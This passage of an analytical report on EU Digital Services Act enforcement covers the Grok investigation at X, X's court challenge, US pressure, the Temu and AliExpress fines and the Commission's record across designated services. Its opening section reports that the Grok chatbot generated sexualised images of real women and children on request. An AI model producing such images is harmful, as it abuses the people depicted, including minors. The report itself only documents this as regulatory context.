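Grok is a chatbot made by Musk's company xAI. It has been part of X since 2024, where it generates text and images for users and adds context to posts, according to SCL's *European Commission investigates Grok and X recommender systems* (2026). In late 2025 and early 2026, users could ask it to alter photographs of real people, and it produced sexualised images of women and children. *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act* (Vergnolle, 2026) cites a figure of at least 23,000 images of child sexual abuse.

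On 26 January 2026 the Commission opened a new investigation into two issues, described in its *Commission investigates Grok and X's recommender systems under the Digital Services Act* (2026). The first is whether X properly assessed and reduced the risks of adding Grok to its service, including illegal content, gender-based violence and harm to people's well-being. The second is whether X sent the Commission a separate risk assessment before launching features that critically changed its risks. On the same day the Commission extended its 2023 proceedings to cover the systems that choose which posts users see, including X's switch to one based on Grok, as PPC Land's *Europe confronts X over Grok risks* reported.

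The DSA could cover Grok without anyone counting Grok's users or deciding whether a chatbot is a platform. A designated provider must assess risks from its service "and its related systems, including algorithmic systems". X was already designated when it added Grok, so its duties extended to Grok.

This works only if the provider or, if it doesn't, the Commission treats the feature as part of the service. Vergnolle found that none of X's three annual risk reports assessed Grok. She examined the legal and technical links between the two and concluded that Grok is either part of X or a related system and should have been included in those reports. In one report, X classed the spread of child sexual abuse material as a "low risk item". Because companies write their own assessments, they can leave out a feature, and nobody may notice until it does harm.

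The Commission had warnings. On 14 March 2024, 22 months before it opened the Grok case, it asked X about the risks of AI-generated content. In July 2025 the Polish government and some members of the European Parliament urged it to investigate Grok over antisemitic posts. Designation allowed the Commission to investigate the chatbot early, but it did not open formal proceedings until the images had spread.

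There has been little visible progress since. The Commission's list showed no further step in the Grok case by 6 November 2026, and Vergnolle described the investigation as undecided on 3 December. She argues that if the Commission cannot enforce the law over child abuse images, where illegality is least in doubt, it will struggle with disinformation or addictive design. Her comparison is slightly oversimplified, because the Commission must prove failures in X's risk management as well as the illegality of the images. But the missing advance assessment looks much easier to settle, because the Commission only has to establish whether X sent a report before launch. That should be about as easy as establishing the faults in the advertising archive.

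An EU ban on AI tools that undress people in pictures took effect the week Vergnolle's article appeared. She asks whether enforcing existing law would have been better than adding to it. It might have been for X, but the ban fills a gap, at least on paper, because the DSA's risk duties do not cover small websites that offer the same tool.

### The challenge in court

*X challenges €120m Digital Services Act fine at EU court* (Brandstätter and Crofts, 2026) reports that the General Court registered three actions on 16 February 2026, one by Musk, one by X.AI Holdings, and one by X's Irish subsidiary together with X Holdings. In a statement quoted by the security company Bitdefender, X blamed the fine on "an incomplete and superficial investigation" and "a tortured interpretation of the obligations under the DSA". *X challenges €120m fine under EU censorship law at top European court* (2026),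 a press release from ADF International, a legal advocacy group that supports the challenge, calls the DSA "an online censorship law".

EUR-Lex's *Action brought on 16 February 2026* (2026) summarises the eight pleas of X.AI Holdings. The company says that it is not the provider of X, that competition law's concept of a single economic unit does not apply to the DSA, and that the Commission read all three duties too broadly. It also argues that the Commission gave inadequate reasons for the fine and ignored the novelty of the alleged breaches. The Commission treated the newness of the law as a mitigating factor, so this last argument looks weak unless the company can show that the reduction was too small.

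X.AI Holdings' strongest argument is procedural. In July 2024, the Commission addressed its preliminary findings to the Irish subsidiary, X Holdings and Musk. X.AI Holdings became a parent company later, and says the Commission fined it without first notifying it of the objections, and for a period that began before it was incorporated. The Commission's position is that the whole group is one provider, and that this provider had a chance to reply. If the court rejects that position, X.AI Holdings may not have to pay, but the other three would still owe the full fine unless their own cases succeed.

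X still had to make a provisional payment or provide a financial guarantee while the case was pending. The General Court had apparently not ruled by early December 2026.

### Washington's reaction and the Commission's reply

The day before the Commission announced the fine, US Vice President JD Vance accused the Commission of punishing X for refusing to censor, and wrote that the EU should not be "attacking American companies over garbage". Secretary of State Marco Rubio called the fine "an attack on all American tech platforms and the American people". Brendan Carr, chair of the US communications regulator, said that Europe was fining a successful American company for its success, according to Axios' *Trump allies back Elon Musk's X* (2025).

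Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, said the decision was about transparency and had "nothing to do with censorship", The Journal reported. Thomas Regnier, the Commission's spokesman, denied that it was targeting any company or country.

The Commission has the stronger argument about the decision itself, because none of the orders in it requires X to remove a post or suspend an account, and two require X to disclose more. The censorship charge is more relevant to the undecided case, where the Commission could find that X did too little about illegal content and disinformation. Even there, whether an order restricted lawful speech would depend on what the Commission told X to do.

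On 23 December 2025 the State Department barred five Europeans from the United States, including Thierry Breton, the former EU technology commissioner. Rubio called them "leading figures of the global censorship-industrial complex" (ABA Journal, *Europe condemns U.S. move to bar individuals over tech monitoring*). The others were campaigners against disinformation, and Breton called the ban a "witch hunt" (Bahgat, 2025, *US bans ex-EU commissioner, others over social media rules*). The European Commission (2025) strongly condemned the bans and asserted the EU's "sovereign right to regulate economic activity".

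### Did pressure delay the decision?

The most direct evidence comes from three officials who told the *Financial Times* in July 2025, during EU tariff negotiations with the United States, that the Commission would miss its aim of finishing the X case before the summer break. They said a decision would probably follow once the trade talks were clearer. "It's all tied up," one said, according to the version The Irish Times published as *Brussels stalls probe into Elon Musk's X amid US trade talks* (2025). The Commission replied that enforcement was independent of the negotiations.

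The following month, *EU's X investigation under DSA delayed by procedures, not politics* (Newman, 2025) attributed the caution to concern about getting the procedure right in the first major case. The record partly supports this. X's owners reorganised the company in the spring of 2025, the Commission asked about the new structure on 2 June, and X answered on 20 June. The Commission needed those answers to decide whom to fine. But the reorganisation does not explain the eight months between X's reply to the preliminary findings and the Commission's request, during which X wrote to ask for prompt feedback.

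Other reports describe pressure but don't show that it worked. In August 2025 the United States wanted a joint trade statement to leave room for concessions on the DSA, according to Bloomberg's *EU-US Trade Statement Held Up Over Digital Laws, FT Says* (2025). Zach Meyers, a think-tank researcher quoted in The Parliament Magazine's *Blackmail or realpolitik?*, spoke of a "perception" that politics influenced enforcement.

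Both explanations could be true, since a Commission worried about its first case could also have preferred to wait for the trade talks. The officials' account is good evidence that trade affected the timing in the summer of 2025, though the officials are anonymous and the Commission denies their account. There is no comparable evidence that pressure changed the findings or the size of the fine, or that it explains the lack of progress on Grok.

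In April 2025, during the same dispute, the Commission still fined Apple and Meta a total of €700 million under the Digital Markets Act, which sets deadlines for decisions. The DSA sets none, so the Commission could postpone the X decision without having to explain why.

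## Temu and AliExpress, and the duty to assess and reduce risk

The Commission fined X for faults that anyone could see from outside the company. In 2026 it fined two Chinese marketplaces, Temu and AliExpress, for failing to properly assess the risk of illegal and unsafe products on their own sites, which is harder for outsiders to see. It also found that AliExpress had done too little to reduce that risk. These duties to assess and reduce risk are the part of the DSA closest to the AI Act's systemic-risk tier, which requires developers to do the same for their own models.

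### What the law asks for

Article 34 of the DSA requires a designated provider to "diligently identify, analyse and assess" its systemic risks. The assessment must be specific to the service and proportionate to the risks, taking into account their severity and probability. The provider must examine how its recommendation, moderation and advertising systems, its terms and conditions, and its use of data affect those risks. It must also consider whether people manipulate the service to spread illegal content. Article 35 requires the provider to reduce the risks it finds.

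The DSA does not say what share of listings may be illegal, how many moderators a marketplace needs or how many products it should test. "Diligently" describes effort, so a marketplace does not break Article 34 merely because someone sells a dangerous toy on it, and it can break the article even if nobody is hurt. The Next Web's *Brussels fines Temu €200M under the DSA* pointed out that other large platforms have unsafe products too, and that the Commission faulted Temu for lacking systems to find and remove them.

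The duties to assess and reduce risk depend on each other. A provider that underestimates a risk can make weak safeguards look sufficient, and a regulator that trusted the provider's assessment would find nothing wrong with the assessment or the safeguards. The Commission therefore needed its own evidence of the danger, and it gathered some in both cases.

### How Temu entered the tier

Temu opened in the EU in April 2023, two months after the first user numbers were due. Its provider, Whaleco Technology Limited in Ireland, later reported 75 million monthly users, two-thirds more than the threshold. The Commission designated the service on 31 May 2024 and did not have to show that its products were dangerous.

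BEUC, which represents 45 consumer organisations in 31 countries, filed complaints against Temu that same month. The complaints could play no legal part in the designation, but they helped trigger the investigation, according to *EU Tests Limits of Platform ‘Risk Assessments’ with €200 Million Temu Fine* (Jahangir, 2026).

The Commission sent Temu a first request for information on 28 June 2024, four weeks after designating it and three months before the heavier duties began. Temu delivered its first risk assessment at the end of September. The Commission asked more questions on 11 October and opened formal proceedings on 31 October. The European Commission's *Commission opens formal proceedings against Temu under the Digital Services Act* (2024) lists four subjects: illegal products, potentially addictive design, the systems that recommend purchases, and researchers' access to data.

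The Commission was investigating Temu 18 months after the platform entered the market, and within five months of designating it. A test that required the Commission to prove danger first would almost certainly have taken longer, as the General Court argued in the Zalando and Amazon cases. The weakness is that Temu had no duty to assess its systemic risks for about the first 17 of those months, although tens of millions of people were using it.

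### Buying the chargers

The Commission hired an independent testing organisation to buy products on Temu as a mystery shopper. A very high percentage of the chargers it selected failed basic safety tests. A high percentage of the baby toys posed risks of medium to high severity, because they contained chemicals above the legal limits or had detachable parts that could suffocate a child. According to the European Commission's *Commission fines Temu €200 million for breaching the Digital Services Act* (2026), data from customs and national product safety authorities also showed high rates of non-compliance in the categories tested.

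The Commission first set out this case in its preliminary findings of 28 July 2025. Temu said then that it would continue to cooperate fully, according to Euronews (2025). Ten months later, on 28 May 2026, the Commission fined it €200 million for three faults in its 2024 risk assessment:

- Temu relied on general information about online shopping instead of evidence about its own service, such as public reports and product tests.
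- It seriously underestimated how often customers were likely to come across illegal items.
- It did not properly assess how its recommendation systems, and a programme that pays influencers to promote products, could spread them.

The last point widens what a marketplace must examine, because influencers mostly promote products on other companies' sites. Catalina Goanta, who researches affiliate marketing at Utrecht University, told Jahangir that the Commission had not previously recognised influencer marketing as a risk factor under Article 34.

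The test purchases only had to show that Temu's estimate was wrong, which is much easier than measuring the true rate of unsafe goods. If 5% of a marketplace's chargers were unsafe, as it believed, and a tester bought 20 at random, the chance of ten or more failing would be about one in 90 million. A small sample can therefore refute a low estimate, even if it is too small to show whether the true rate is 40% or 70%.

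This works only if the sample is fairly random. If testers choose listings that look suspicious, a high failure rate shows only that dangerous chargers exist, which Temu need not deny. Customs data have the same weakness, since officers tend to open parcels they already suspect. BEUC's tests, published in February 2025, point the same way as the Commission's. Some toys from Temu contained up to 240 times the legal limit of phthalates, which may harm reproduction, Jahangir reported. None of these samples is ideal, but it would be odd if they all misled in the same direction.

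The Commission's broader statement, that customers are "very likely" to encounter illegal items, is less damning than it sounds. If only 2% of listings were illegal, 87% of shoppers who scrolled past 100 listings would encounter at least one illegal item, so many careful marketplaces might fail that test. The first fault is the strongest finding because it can be checked without sampling. The law requires an assessment to be specific to the service, and anyone who reads Temu's can see whether it was.

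### The size of Temu's fine and its reply

The Commission said it considered the nature of the breach, the number of EU users affected and how long the breach lasted. It called the failure to assess risks properly "particularly serious", the same rating it had given X's checkmark, but it didn't announce a formula.

The fine was less than a tenth of the legal maximum, which is 6% of worldwide turnover, whichever of two reported turnover figures is used. Eunews put turnover at €79.5 billion for 2025, which would make the maximum almost €4.8 billion. The Next Web used $55 billion for Temu's parent, PDD Holdings, which gives $3.3 billion.

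Temu called the fine disproportionate and said that the decision concerned its first assessment, in 2024, and did not reflect the current state of its systems. The objection has some merit, because the breach did concern that assessment, and no company then had a Commission decision showing what an adequate one looked like. But the Commission had also examined an interim assessment from 2025 before it imposed the fine. A senior official added that studies by consumer associations and others had already found many non-compliant products on the site, so these were "things Temu should have been aware of", Eunews reported. The law's newness is less of an excuse for leaving out evidence about Temu's own site than it would be for misjudging a hard question.

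### A plan to measure, then a case about the products

The Commission accepted Temu's action plan on 26 October 2026. The Brussels Times' *EU forces Temu to act after €200m fine under European digital law* (2026) describes its five measures. Temu will analyse the risks of its own platform, use "reliable metrics" to check whether its safeguards work, and assess the limits of its moderation. It will also examine whether its recommendation systems spread illegal goods and how sellers use its features to promote them. Temu has four months, until late February 2027, to carry out the plan, and must produce an interim risk assessment for the six months to 30 November, according to EconoTimes' *EU Gives Temu Four Months to Carry Out Digital Services Act Plan* (2026).

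All five measures are about understanding the danger. The fine covered only Article 34, so the plan had to fix only the risk assessment. Temu could in principle carry out the whole plan while the same chargers stayed on sale.

Three weeks later, on 17 November, the Commission turned to the products and issued preliminary findings that Temu had also breached Article 35, the duty to reduce risk. According to the findings, as reported in *Temu faces EU fine of up to 6%* (Rijo, 2026), Temu asks sellers for safety test reports on only a very small share of products and often does not check the reports it receives. Its moderation looks mainly at the information in a listing. When it penalises a seller, it closes one store, and the trader can carry on through others. Rijo notes that the Commission gave no figures for any of this.

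The Commission's most telling allegation is that Temu does not give priority to toys, electronics and cosmetics when it inspects products, though Temu itself classes them as high-risk. It also says Temu often failed to follow up its spot checks and did not increase inspections as the number of listings grew. If that is right, Temu knew which products were high-risk and did not act on that knowledge, which is easier to prove than a failure rate across the whole site.

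This gives companies an incentive to write vague assessments, because a candid one gives the Commission a standard to judge them by. The May fine reduces that incentive, because a generic assessment is now a breach in itself. It doesn't remove it, since a company can still be specific about small risks and vague about large ones.

The Commission has not yet made a final decision on these findings. The parts of its original investigation on addictive design, recommendation systems and researchers' access to data were still open when it fined Temu in May.

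### Why AliExpress both settled and paid

AliExpress, the Alibaba group's international marketplace, was among the first 19 services the Commission designated in April 2023. The Commission opened proceedings against it on 14 March 2024 over many suspected breaches, including in its complaint handling and identity checks on traders. On 18 June 2025, the Commission accepted binding commitments on most of these issues and issued preliminary findings on the rest, which concerned whether AliExpress had properly assessed and reduced the risk of illegal products.

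The commitments covered areas such as the system for reporting illegal products, transparency about advertising and recommendations, and the tracing of traders. Most of these are features that a company can build and an outsider can inspect. To check a promise to have fewer illegal products, somebody would instead have to decide how many is few enough and then count them.

Jahangir (2026), in *EU Turns to Online Marketplaces After Record AliExpress Fine*, reported that the Commission found AliExpress's commitments lacked measurable targets and outside verification. The lack of outside verification is hard to reconcile with the Commission's own list, which shows a monitoring trustee for the commitments. The criticism probably concerned what AliExpress had offered on illegal products, the part the Commission did not settle.

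On 20 July 2026 the Commission fined AliExpress €550 million, the largest DSA fine up to then. CDE Almería, a Spanish documentation centre on the EU, published a near-complete version of the announcement as CDE Almería's *La Comisión multa a AliExpress con 550 millones de euros*. The Commission examined the company's risk assessments for 2023 and 2024 and found that AliExpress had:

- overestimated how well it detected and removed illegal products;
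- failed to compare the number of its moderators with their workload;
- not properly assessed how its recommendations and advertising spread illegal goods;
- used only one quantitative indicator, which did not show whether moderation kept illegal products from appearing or coming back.

A single indicator could mislead. For example, a marketplace might measure the share of detected illegal listings that it removes. If it has 10,000 illegal listings, detects 1,000 and removes them all, it scores 100% while 9,000 remain on sale. The Commission did not say in its announcement which indicator AliExpress used, but it said that its own tests found a high volume of illegal products still circulating.

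The fine also covered Article 35, because the Commission found that four of AliExpress's safeguards did not work:

| Safeguard | What the Commission found |
|---|---|
| Detection of illegal products | Counterfeits, unsafe toys and dangerous cosmetics stayed online for weeks, even after AliExpress had detected them |
| Penalties for sellers | AliExpress did not enforce its own policy, and penalised stores kept trading |
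| Product compliance checks | Sellers put goods in the wrong category to get easier requirements, and too few staff checked |
| Brand authorisation, meant to stop counterfeits | Understaffed and easy to get round, so that AliExpress removed many fakes only after they had gone on sale |

The Commission found that AliExpress's breaches lasted until at least June 2025, when it sent its preliminary findings. It reduced the fine partly because the DSA was new (PPC Land, *EU fines AliExpress 550 million euros over unsafe product failures*, 2026).

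AliExpress paid 2.75 times as much as Temu, partly because it has a larger audience. The Commission's Henna Virkkunen told reporters that AliExpress had 193 million users in Europe in 2025 and Temu had 130 million, according to The Standard, a Hong Kong newspaper. That is about 1.5 times as many, so the rest of the difference presumably comes from the second breach and the longer period. The Commission's list still gives older figures of 104.3 million for AliExpress and 75 million for Temu. These make no difference to designation, but a company whose fine depends on the number of people affected has good reason to ask which count the Commission used.

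### How much proof the Commission needed

In both cases, the Commission had to show that the company's account of its own risks was inadequate when compared with evidence the company had or could have obtained. It did not have to prove that a product had injured anyone, or count the illegal listings.

The Temu tests examined the goods themselves, which gives strong evidence of danger but weaker evidence of poor safeguards, because a seller can hide a bad circuit even from a careful marketplace. For AliExpress, officials tested how the site handled illegal products. They found that it recommended or advertised many of them before effectively removing them, and that detected products stayed online for weeks. This is better evidence of poor safeguards, because AliExpress could not blame the delay on difficulty in detecting the products.

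Virkkunen said "Scale is not an excuse" in the European Commission's *Commission fines AliExpress €550 million for breaching the Digital Services Act* (2026). She was rejecting an argument AliExpress might still make, that a site with so many sellers will always have some bad ones. She is right that size does not excuse weeks of delay, but the announcement does not specify how many moderators would have been enough.

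The law firm Lewis Silkin's *European Commission fines AliExpress a record €550 million* (2026) draws the lesson that platforms need robust evidence and meaningful metrics to show that they have assessed and reduced their risks. The decisions support a more specific list of what an adequate assessment needs:

- evidence from the service itself;
- attention to what outsiders have already found;
- a check of moderation capacity against workload;
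- an account of how recommendations, advertising and paid promotion spread the problem;
- more than one measure of whether the safeguards work.

They set no acceptable rate of illegal goods, and a company that did everything on this list could still have many.

The 45-million-user threshold lets the Commission designate a service without arguing about its risk. The Commission still has to argue about risk when it enforces the duties, in as much detail as the General Court wanted to avoid at designation. The benefit is that it can choose which services to pursue. It could test chargers from Temu while leaving Zalando's risk assessment alone, and both companies' duties applied in the meantime.

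Outside evidence was important in both investigations, and the Commission cited information from third parties each time. According to Jahangir, the board of national coordinators concluded in its second annual risk report, published in July 2026, that outsiders consistently found risks that platforms' own assessments had missed. Marketplaces suit this kind of checking because a consumer group can buy a toy and send it to a laboratory.

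National regulators have done less with the DSA's ordinary rules. PPC Land reported that Germany's coordinator opened proceedings on 1.3% of the complaints it received in its first full year and imposed no fines. Some of those complaints must have concerned services based in other member states, which Germany does not supervise, so the figure makes it look more passive than it was.

### Whether the companies changed

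Temu said in May that it had strengthened its risk assessment, governance and user protection since 2024. AliExpress told Jahangir that the fine ignored its "sound risk management framework" and its proactive improvements.

The public evidence does not settle the matter. The November findings count against Temu, but they are provisional and Temu has not yet had its chance to answer them. The Commission's findings on AliExpress run only to June 2025, more than a year before the fine, so the company may have improved before it was fined. AliExpress had until 20 October 2026 to submit its own action plan. If it did so on the last day, and the board and the Commission each take their full month, the Commission will decide around 20 December.

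A good check would be to repeat the test purchases, buying the same kinds of chargers and toys in the same way, and compare the failure rates. Counting unsafe parcels would be a poor substitute, because the €3 customs charge that the EU introduced on cheap parcels from China on 1 July 2026 could reduce their number even if neither marketplace became more careful. The charge would have less effect on the share of products that fail a test.

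AliExpress said it planned to appeal (Oelofse, 2026, *AliExpress hit with record EU fine*). It told other news outlets only that it was considering all available options, the same response Temu gave in May. A company has two months and ten days from notification to ask the General Court to annul a Commission decision. That gave Temu until early August and AliExpress until about the end of September, but it is unclear whether either filed a case.

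A challenge to either fine would give the EU courts their first chance to say what "diligently" means in Article 34. They would also have more freedom than in the designation cases, where they asked only whether lawmakers had made a manifest error, because Article 81 of the DSA lets them cancel, reduce or increase a fine.

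## What the Commission has done with all 28 designated services

The Commission has fined only X, Temu and AliExpress under the DSA. It has opened formal proceedings against nine other services in the upper tier and none against the remaining 16. The table below groups all 28 by type, using the Commission's list as updated on 6 November 2026. It omits Stripchat, which also faces proceedings but left the tier in 2025.

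| Type of service | Proceedings opened | No proceedings | Fines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Social media and video (9) | Facebook, Instagram, Snapchat, TikTok, X | LinkedIn, Pinterest, Reddit, YouTube | X, €120 million |
| Shopping and travel (7) | AliExpress, Booking.com, Shein, Temu | Amazon, Google Shopping, Zalando | AliExpress, €550 million; Temu, €200 million |
| Adult sites (3) | Pornhub, XNXX, XVideos | – | – |
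| Search engines (3) | – | Bing, ChatGPT, Google Search | – |
| App stores (2) | – | App Store, Google Play | – |
| Other (4) | – | Google Maps, Roblox, WhatsApp, Wikipedia | – |
| **Total (28)** | **12** | **16** | **€870 million** |

Four of the 16 are too new to provide much evidence. WhatsApp joined the tier in January 2026. ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox joined on 31 August, so the heavier duties for those three start only at the end of December. The other 24 designated services have been in the tier for more than two years, and the Commission has opened proceedings against 12 of them.

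Some services face more than one case. In *Waiting for the DSA's Big Enforcement Moment*, Jóźwiak (2025) counted 14 proceedings by November 2025. The count includes Stripchat's and treats Facebook and Instagram separately. The Commission has since opened four more, against Shein, Snapchat, Booking.com and X again, this time over Grok, bringing the total to 18.

### Questions for almost everyone

The Commission began with requests for information, and by September 2024 it had sent them to 23 of the 25 services then designated, according to the research firm Cullen International (2024). The Commission's list shows 74 requests to the services now designated: 15 in 2023, 48 in 2024, 11 in 2025 and none in 2026 up to 6 November. As requests fell, preliminary findings became more frequent. The Commission issued them on one day in 2024, four days in 2025 and eight days in 2026. Two of those eight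 days, 17 November (against Temu) and 3 December (against Meta), came after the Commission last updated the list.

On 18 January 2024 the Commission sent requests for information to 17 services. For Google Maps, Google Shopping, Pinterest and Zalando, that request is still the only action it has publicly recorded since designating them, and for Wikipedia it has recorded none. Zalando has spent more than three years in court trying to overturn its designation, although the Commission has spent little time investigating it.

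The list probably understates the contact between officials and companies, since the Commission also holds informal talks. Matteo Fabbri told Tech Policy Press, in *What We Don't Know About DSA Enforcement*, that the Commission had not published a total for its requests. The list also seems to contain at least one error. The Commission told Parliament that in October 2025 it questioned Google Play about protecting minors, but the list shows that month's request under Google Search.

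### Size stops mattering inside the tier

The user count determines which services the Commission can supervise, but it does not predict which ones the Commission investigates. The Commission has opened no DSA proceedings against the four largest services in the tier, YouTube, Google Search, Google Play and Google Maps. XNXX, which reports exactly 45 million users, has faced proceedings since May 2025.

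The time between designation and proceedings also varies widely, even for similar companies. Shein and Temu both sell cheap goods shipped largely from China, and the Commission designated Shein five weeks before Temu. It opened proceedings against Temu after five months but against Shein after almost 22 months. The Commission can also act within weeks. It questioned TikTok on 29 November 2024, during Romania's presidential election, ordered it to preserve documents six days later, and opened proceedings on 17 December.

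Choosing services this way takes less work than the risk test that Zalando and Amazon wanted at designation, because the Commission does not have to rank every service or prove that the ones it leaves alone are safe. The 138 people who worked on fee-funded tasks in 2025 could hardly have investigated all 24 services in depth.

This discretion invites suspicion, especially from American officials who say that the EU singles out their companies. Peers sorts the designated companies by nationality, and combining his grouping with the Commission's list gives this result:

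| Where the company comes from | Services in the tier | Proceedings opened | Fines |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 19 | 4 | €120 million |
| China | 4 | 4 | €750 million |
| EU and Canada | 5 | 4 | – |

The American share barely changes when counted by company instead of by service, because the Commission has opened cases against three of 12 American companies. These figures are hard to reconcile with a campaign against American firms. They could raise the suspicion that the Commission treats American companies gently to avoid a trade dispute, but cases against marketplaces and adult sites are also easier to build, because an official can buy a charger or check whether a site asks for proof of age.

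### What the Commission has said about its choices

The Commission has apparently published no criteria for choosing whom to investigate. In April 2025, Sommen (2025), a member of the European Parliament, asked it about the pace of the cases in *Timeframe for the investigations into online platforms under the Digital Services Act*. Virkkunen (2025) replied in *Parliamentary question* that the Commission was pursuing its open investigations "as a matter of priority" while respecting due process and the complexity of each case. She gave no deadline and did not say which cases would come first.

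Officials were more specific in 2026. In January one said the Commission aimed to conclude several cases on the protection of minors that year, MLex reported. In February Prabhat Agarwal, the Commission's director for online platforms, named generative AI and service design among the key issues for 2026 (Brandstätter, 2026, *GenAI, design features are key for 2026 DSA enforcement, commission official says*). The Commission acted on both issues, opening its Grok case in January and issuing findings on TikTok's addictive design in February, but by early December it had apparently not concluded any case on minors.

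The Commission's work on protecting minors shows most clearly how it chooses which services to pursue. In July 2025 it published guidelines on the subject. It then asked Snapchat, YouTube, the App Store and Google Play what they were doing to protect minors, according to the European Commission's *Follow-up to the European Parliament non-legislative resolution of 26 November 2025* (2026). In March 2026 it opened proceedings against Snapchat alone. Publishing a standard, questioning the services most likely to matter and pursuing one is a sensible way to use limited staff. But the Commission has not explained why it chose Snapchat over YouTube, which has four times as many users.

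Priorities also come from outside the Commission's investigation teams. The European Board for Digital Services (2026), on which the national coordinators sit, calls the safety of minors its first working priority and cites a survey in which more than nine in ten Europeans wanted action on it. Complaints from the Irish, Czech and Austrian coordinators fed into the Commission's case on scam advertisements at Meta. The consumer organisation BEUC says in *Meta fails to effectively tackle scams as EU Commission confirms consumer concerns* (2026) that it had also asked the Commission to speed up that case.

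*The Commission takes the lead*, by the law firm Loyens & Loeff, infers from the Commission's record that its two priorities are the duties to assess and reduce risk and the duties of transparency. That is accurate, but these duties make up most of the upper tier's obligations, so knowing the priorities would not help a company predict whether the Commission will act against it next.

The Commission has good reason not to publish a ranking, because companies near the bottom could relax. It could avoid this by explaining its choices afterwards, for instance by saying, a year after a round of questions, which answers had satisfied it. At present a company can challenge a fine in court, but outsiders have little means of judging a decision to leave a service alone.

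### How long cases take

The first fine came 31 months after the first designations. The Commission has now ended seven cases or parts of cases with a fine or binding commitments:

| Case | Opened | Outcome | Months |
|---|---|---|---|
| TikTok Lite rewards | April 2024 | Commitments, August 2024 | 3½ |
| AliExpress, reporting, traders and advertising | March 2024 | Commitments, June 2025 | 15 |
| Temu, risk assessment | October 2024 | Fine, May 2026 | 19 |
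| TikTok, advertising archive | February 2024 | Commitments, December 2025 | 22 |
| X, checkmark, archive and researchers | December 2023 | Fine, December 2025 | 24 |
| AliExpress, illegal products | March 2024 | Fine, July 2026 | 28 |
| Meta, reporting and complaints | April 2024 | Commitments, November 2026 | 31 |

The quickest and the slowest of the seven cases both ended in commitments, so settling is not reliably faster than fining. The median of 22 months understates how long cases take, because it covers only finished ones. The case on illegal content at X has been open for almost 36 months, the one on TikTok's addictive design for more than 33 and the one on scams at Meta for 31.

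Jóźwiak, who works at the University of Amsterdam's DSA Observatory, partly defends the Commission's pace, arguing that it had to build its enforcement team almost from scratch and that its evidence must survive a likely court challenge. The DSA fines were quick compared with the Google Shopping competition case, in which the Commission took nearly seven years to reach a decision, though a platform can redesign itself several times in two years.

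### Meta

Among the cases still open, Meta's has progressed the most in recent weeks. In October 2025 the Commission preliminarily found that Facebook and Instagram made people go through needless steps to report illegal content, and did not let users appealing a post's removal explain their reasons or attach evidence.

On 30 November 2026 the Commission accepted commitments from Meta on both points. People will be able to reach the reporting form within two clicks instead of 11 to 20, and choose a category such as fraud instead of writing a legal explanation, according to EUbusiness' *Brussels accepts Meta commitments to simplify reporting of illegal content* (2026). Meta will also remove prompts urging people to consult a lawyer first. Those who appeal will get a text box and can attach up to three files. In CNA's *Meta avoids EU fine after pledge to make reporting illicit posts easier*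 (2026), the EU's technology chief said people "no longer need to click up to 20 times", but Meta has four months to make the changes, according to the European Commission's *Commission accepts Meta’s commitments under the DSA to simplify reporting illegal content*.

On the same day, the Commission closed other parts of the proceedings in two decisions because the conditions for continuing were not met. These appear to be the first decisions to drop part of a DSA case without finding a breach or accepting commitments.

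Three days later it issued new preliminary findings in the same proceedings, this time on scam advertisements. The European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act* (2026) alleges that Meta failed both to assess the risk properly and to reduce it. Scammers used AI-generated or altered material to make public figures appear to recommend investments, and created fake accounts that posted advertisements in bulk. The Commission wants Meta to consider:

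- verifying who its advertisers are;
- letting users report many suspected scams easily;
- sharing warning signs with banks;
- training its reviewers better.

The Commission says that millions of deceptive advertisements produced billions of impressions in the EU. A billion impressions is only about four for each of Facebook's 259 million users, and the announcement gives neither the period nor the total number of advertisements. The more damaging allegation is that Meta had identified the risk and that it stayed largely unchanged through the company's first four yearly assessments. If the Commission can prove that, it need not determine how many scams a careful platform would let through.

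Separate proceedings from May 2024 concern the effects of Meta's algorithms and addictive design on minors.

### TikTok

TikTok has settled twice. In August 2024 it promised to withdraw the TikTok Lite rewards programme from the EU permanently. On 5 December 2025 the Commission accepted TikTok's commitments on its advertising archive, the same day it fined X €35 million for faults in its own. A settlement requires the company to offer commitments, so the number of fines depends on which companies are willing to settle as well as on how serious the breaches are.

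The larger questions about TikTok are still open. In February 2026 the Commission issued preliminary findings against its infinite scroll, automatic play, push notifications and highly personalised recommendations. These features are closely tied to TikTok's popularity, so it would lose much more by committing to change them than by committing to change an archive. In another set of findings, the Commission said that minors' accounts are not safe enough. It has also not closed the case it opened after the Romanian election.

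### Shein, Snapchat, Booking.com and the adult sites

The Shein case concerns illegal products, addictive design and lack of transparency. The Booking.com case, opened on 21 October 2026, concerns fraudulent listings, phishing scams and paid listings that may not be clearly labelled as advertising. Neither case had reached preliminary findings by early December, and apparently Snapchat's had not either.

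The Commission opened proceedings against Pornhub, Stripchat, XNXX and XVideos on 27 May 2025, over risks to minors and the lack of effective age verification. Ten months later it issued preliminary findings, but its list includes them only for Pornhub, Stripchat and XNXX, and not for XVideos, the largest of the four by reported users. The omission may be another error in the list, since the Commission suspects much the same fault on all four sites.

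### Whether companies change without fines

Defenders of the Commission's record say that fines are a poor measure of it. The European Commission (2026) wrote that some investigations had led platforms to make concrete changes, and it told Parliament that risk assessments "clearly lead to improvements". The best example of a platform making changes is LinkedIn, which did so without formal proceedings. On 14 March 2024 the Commission asked LinkedIn about advertising that might target people by sensitive characteristics. Twelve weeks later LinkedIn announced that it was switching off the function that let advertisers target EU users through their membership of groups. TikTok also made a change when it quickly suspended its Lite rewards.

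These changes are real, and they take few resources for a small authority to secure. But they all concern features that a company can switch off or redesign, and they do not show whether users now see less illegal or harmful material. *Digital rulebook wins flagged by EU Commission as pressure rises* (Tar, 2026) reports that in January 2026 the Commission told lawmakers the law had had a "significant impact" but that compliance was still unsatisfactory.

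The yearly audits seem more encouraging. Positive opinions rose from 72% to 79% between the first and second rounds and negative ones fell from 11% to 6%, according to the accounting firm KPMG (2026). Compact's *Navigating the next phase of the Digital Services Act* also reports that nearly all the first-round audits contained negative conclusions, which is possible because auditors give a separate opinion on each obligation.

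The rise may only partly reflect better compliance. Jóźwiak found that auditors often skipped the most contentious obligations because the Commission was already investigating them, and KPMG likewise says that open investigations constrain the results. Suppose a first round had 100 opinions, with 72 positive, 17 positive with comments and 11 negative. If the Commission then opened cases on five of the negative points and auditors stopped judging them, the next round would show 76% positive and 6% negative, although no company had improved. Nobody has shown that this explains the actual change.

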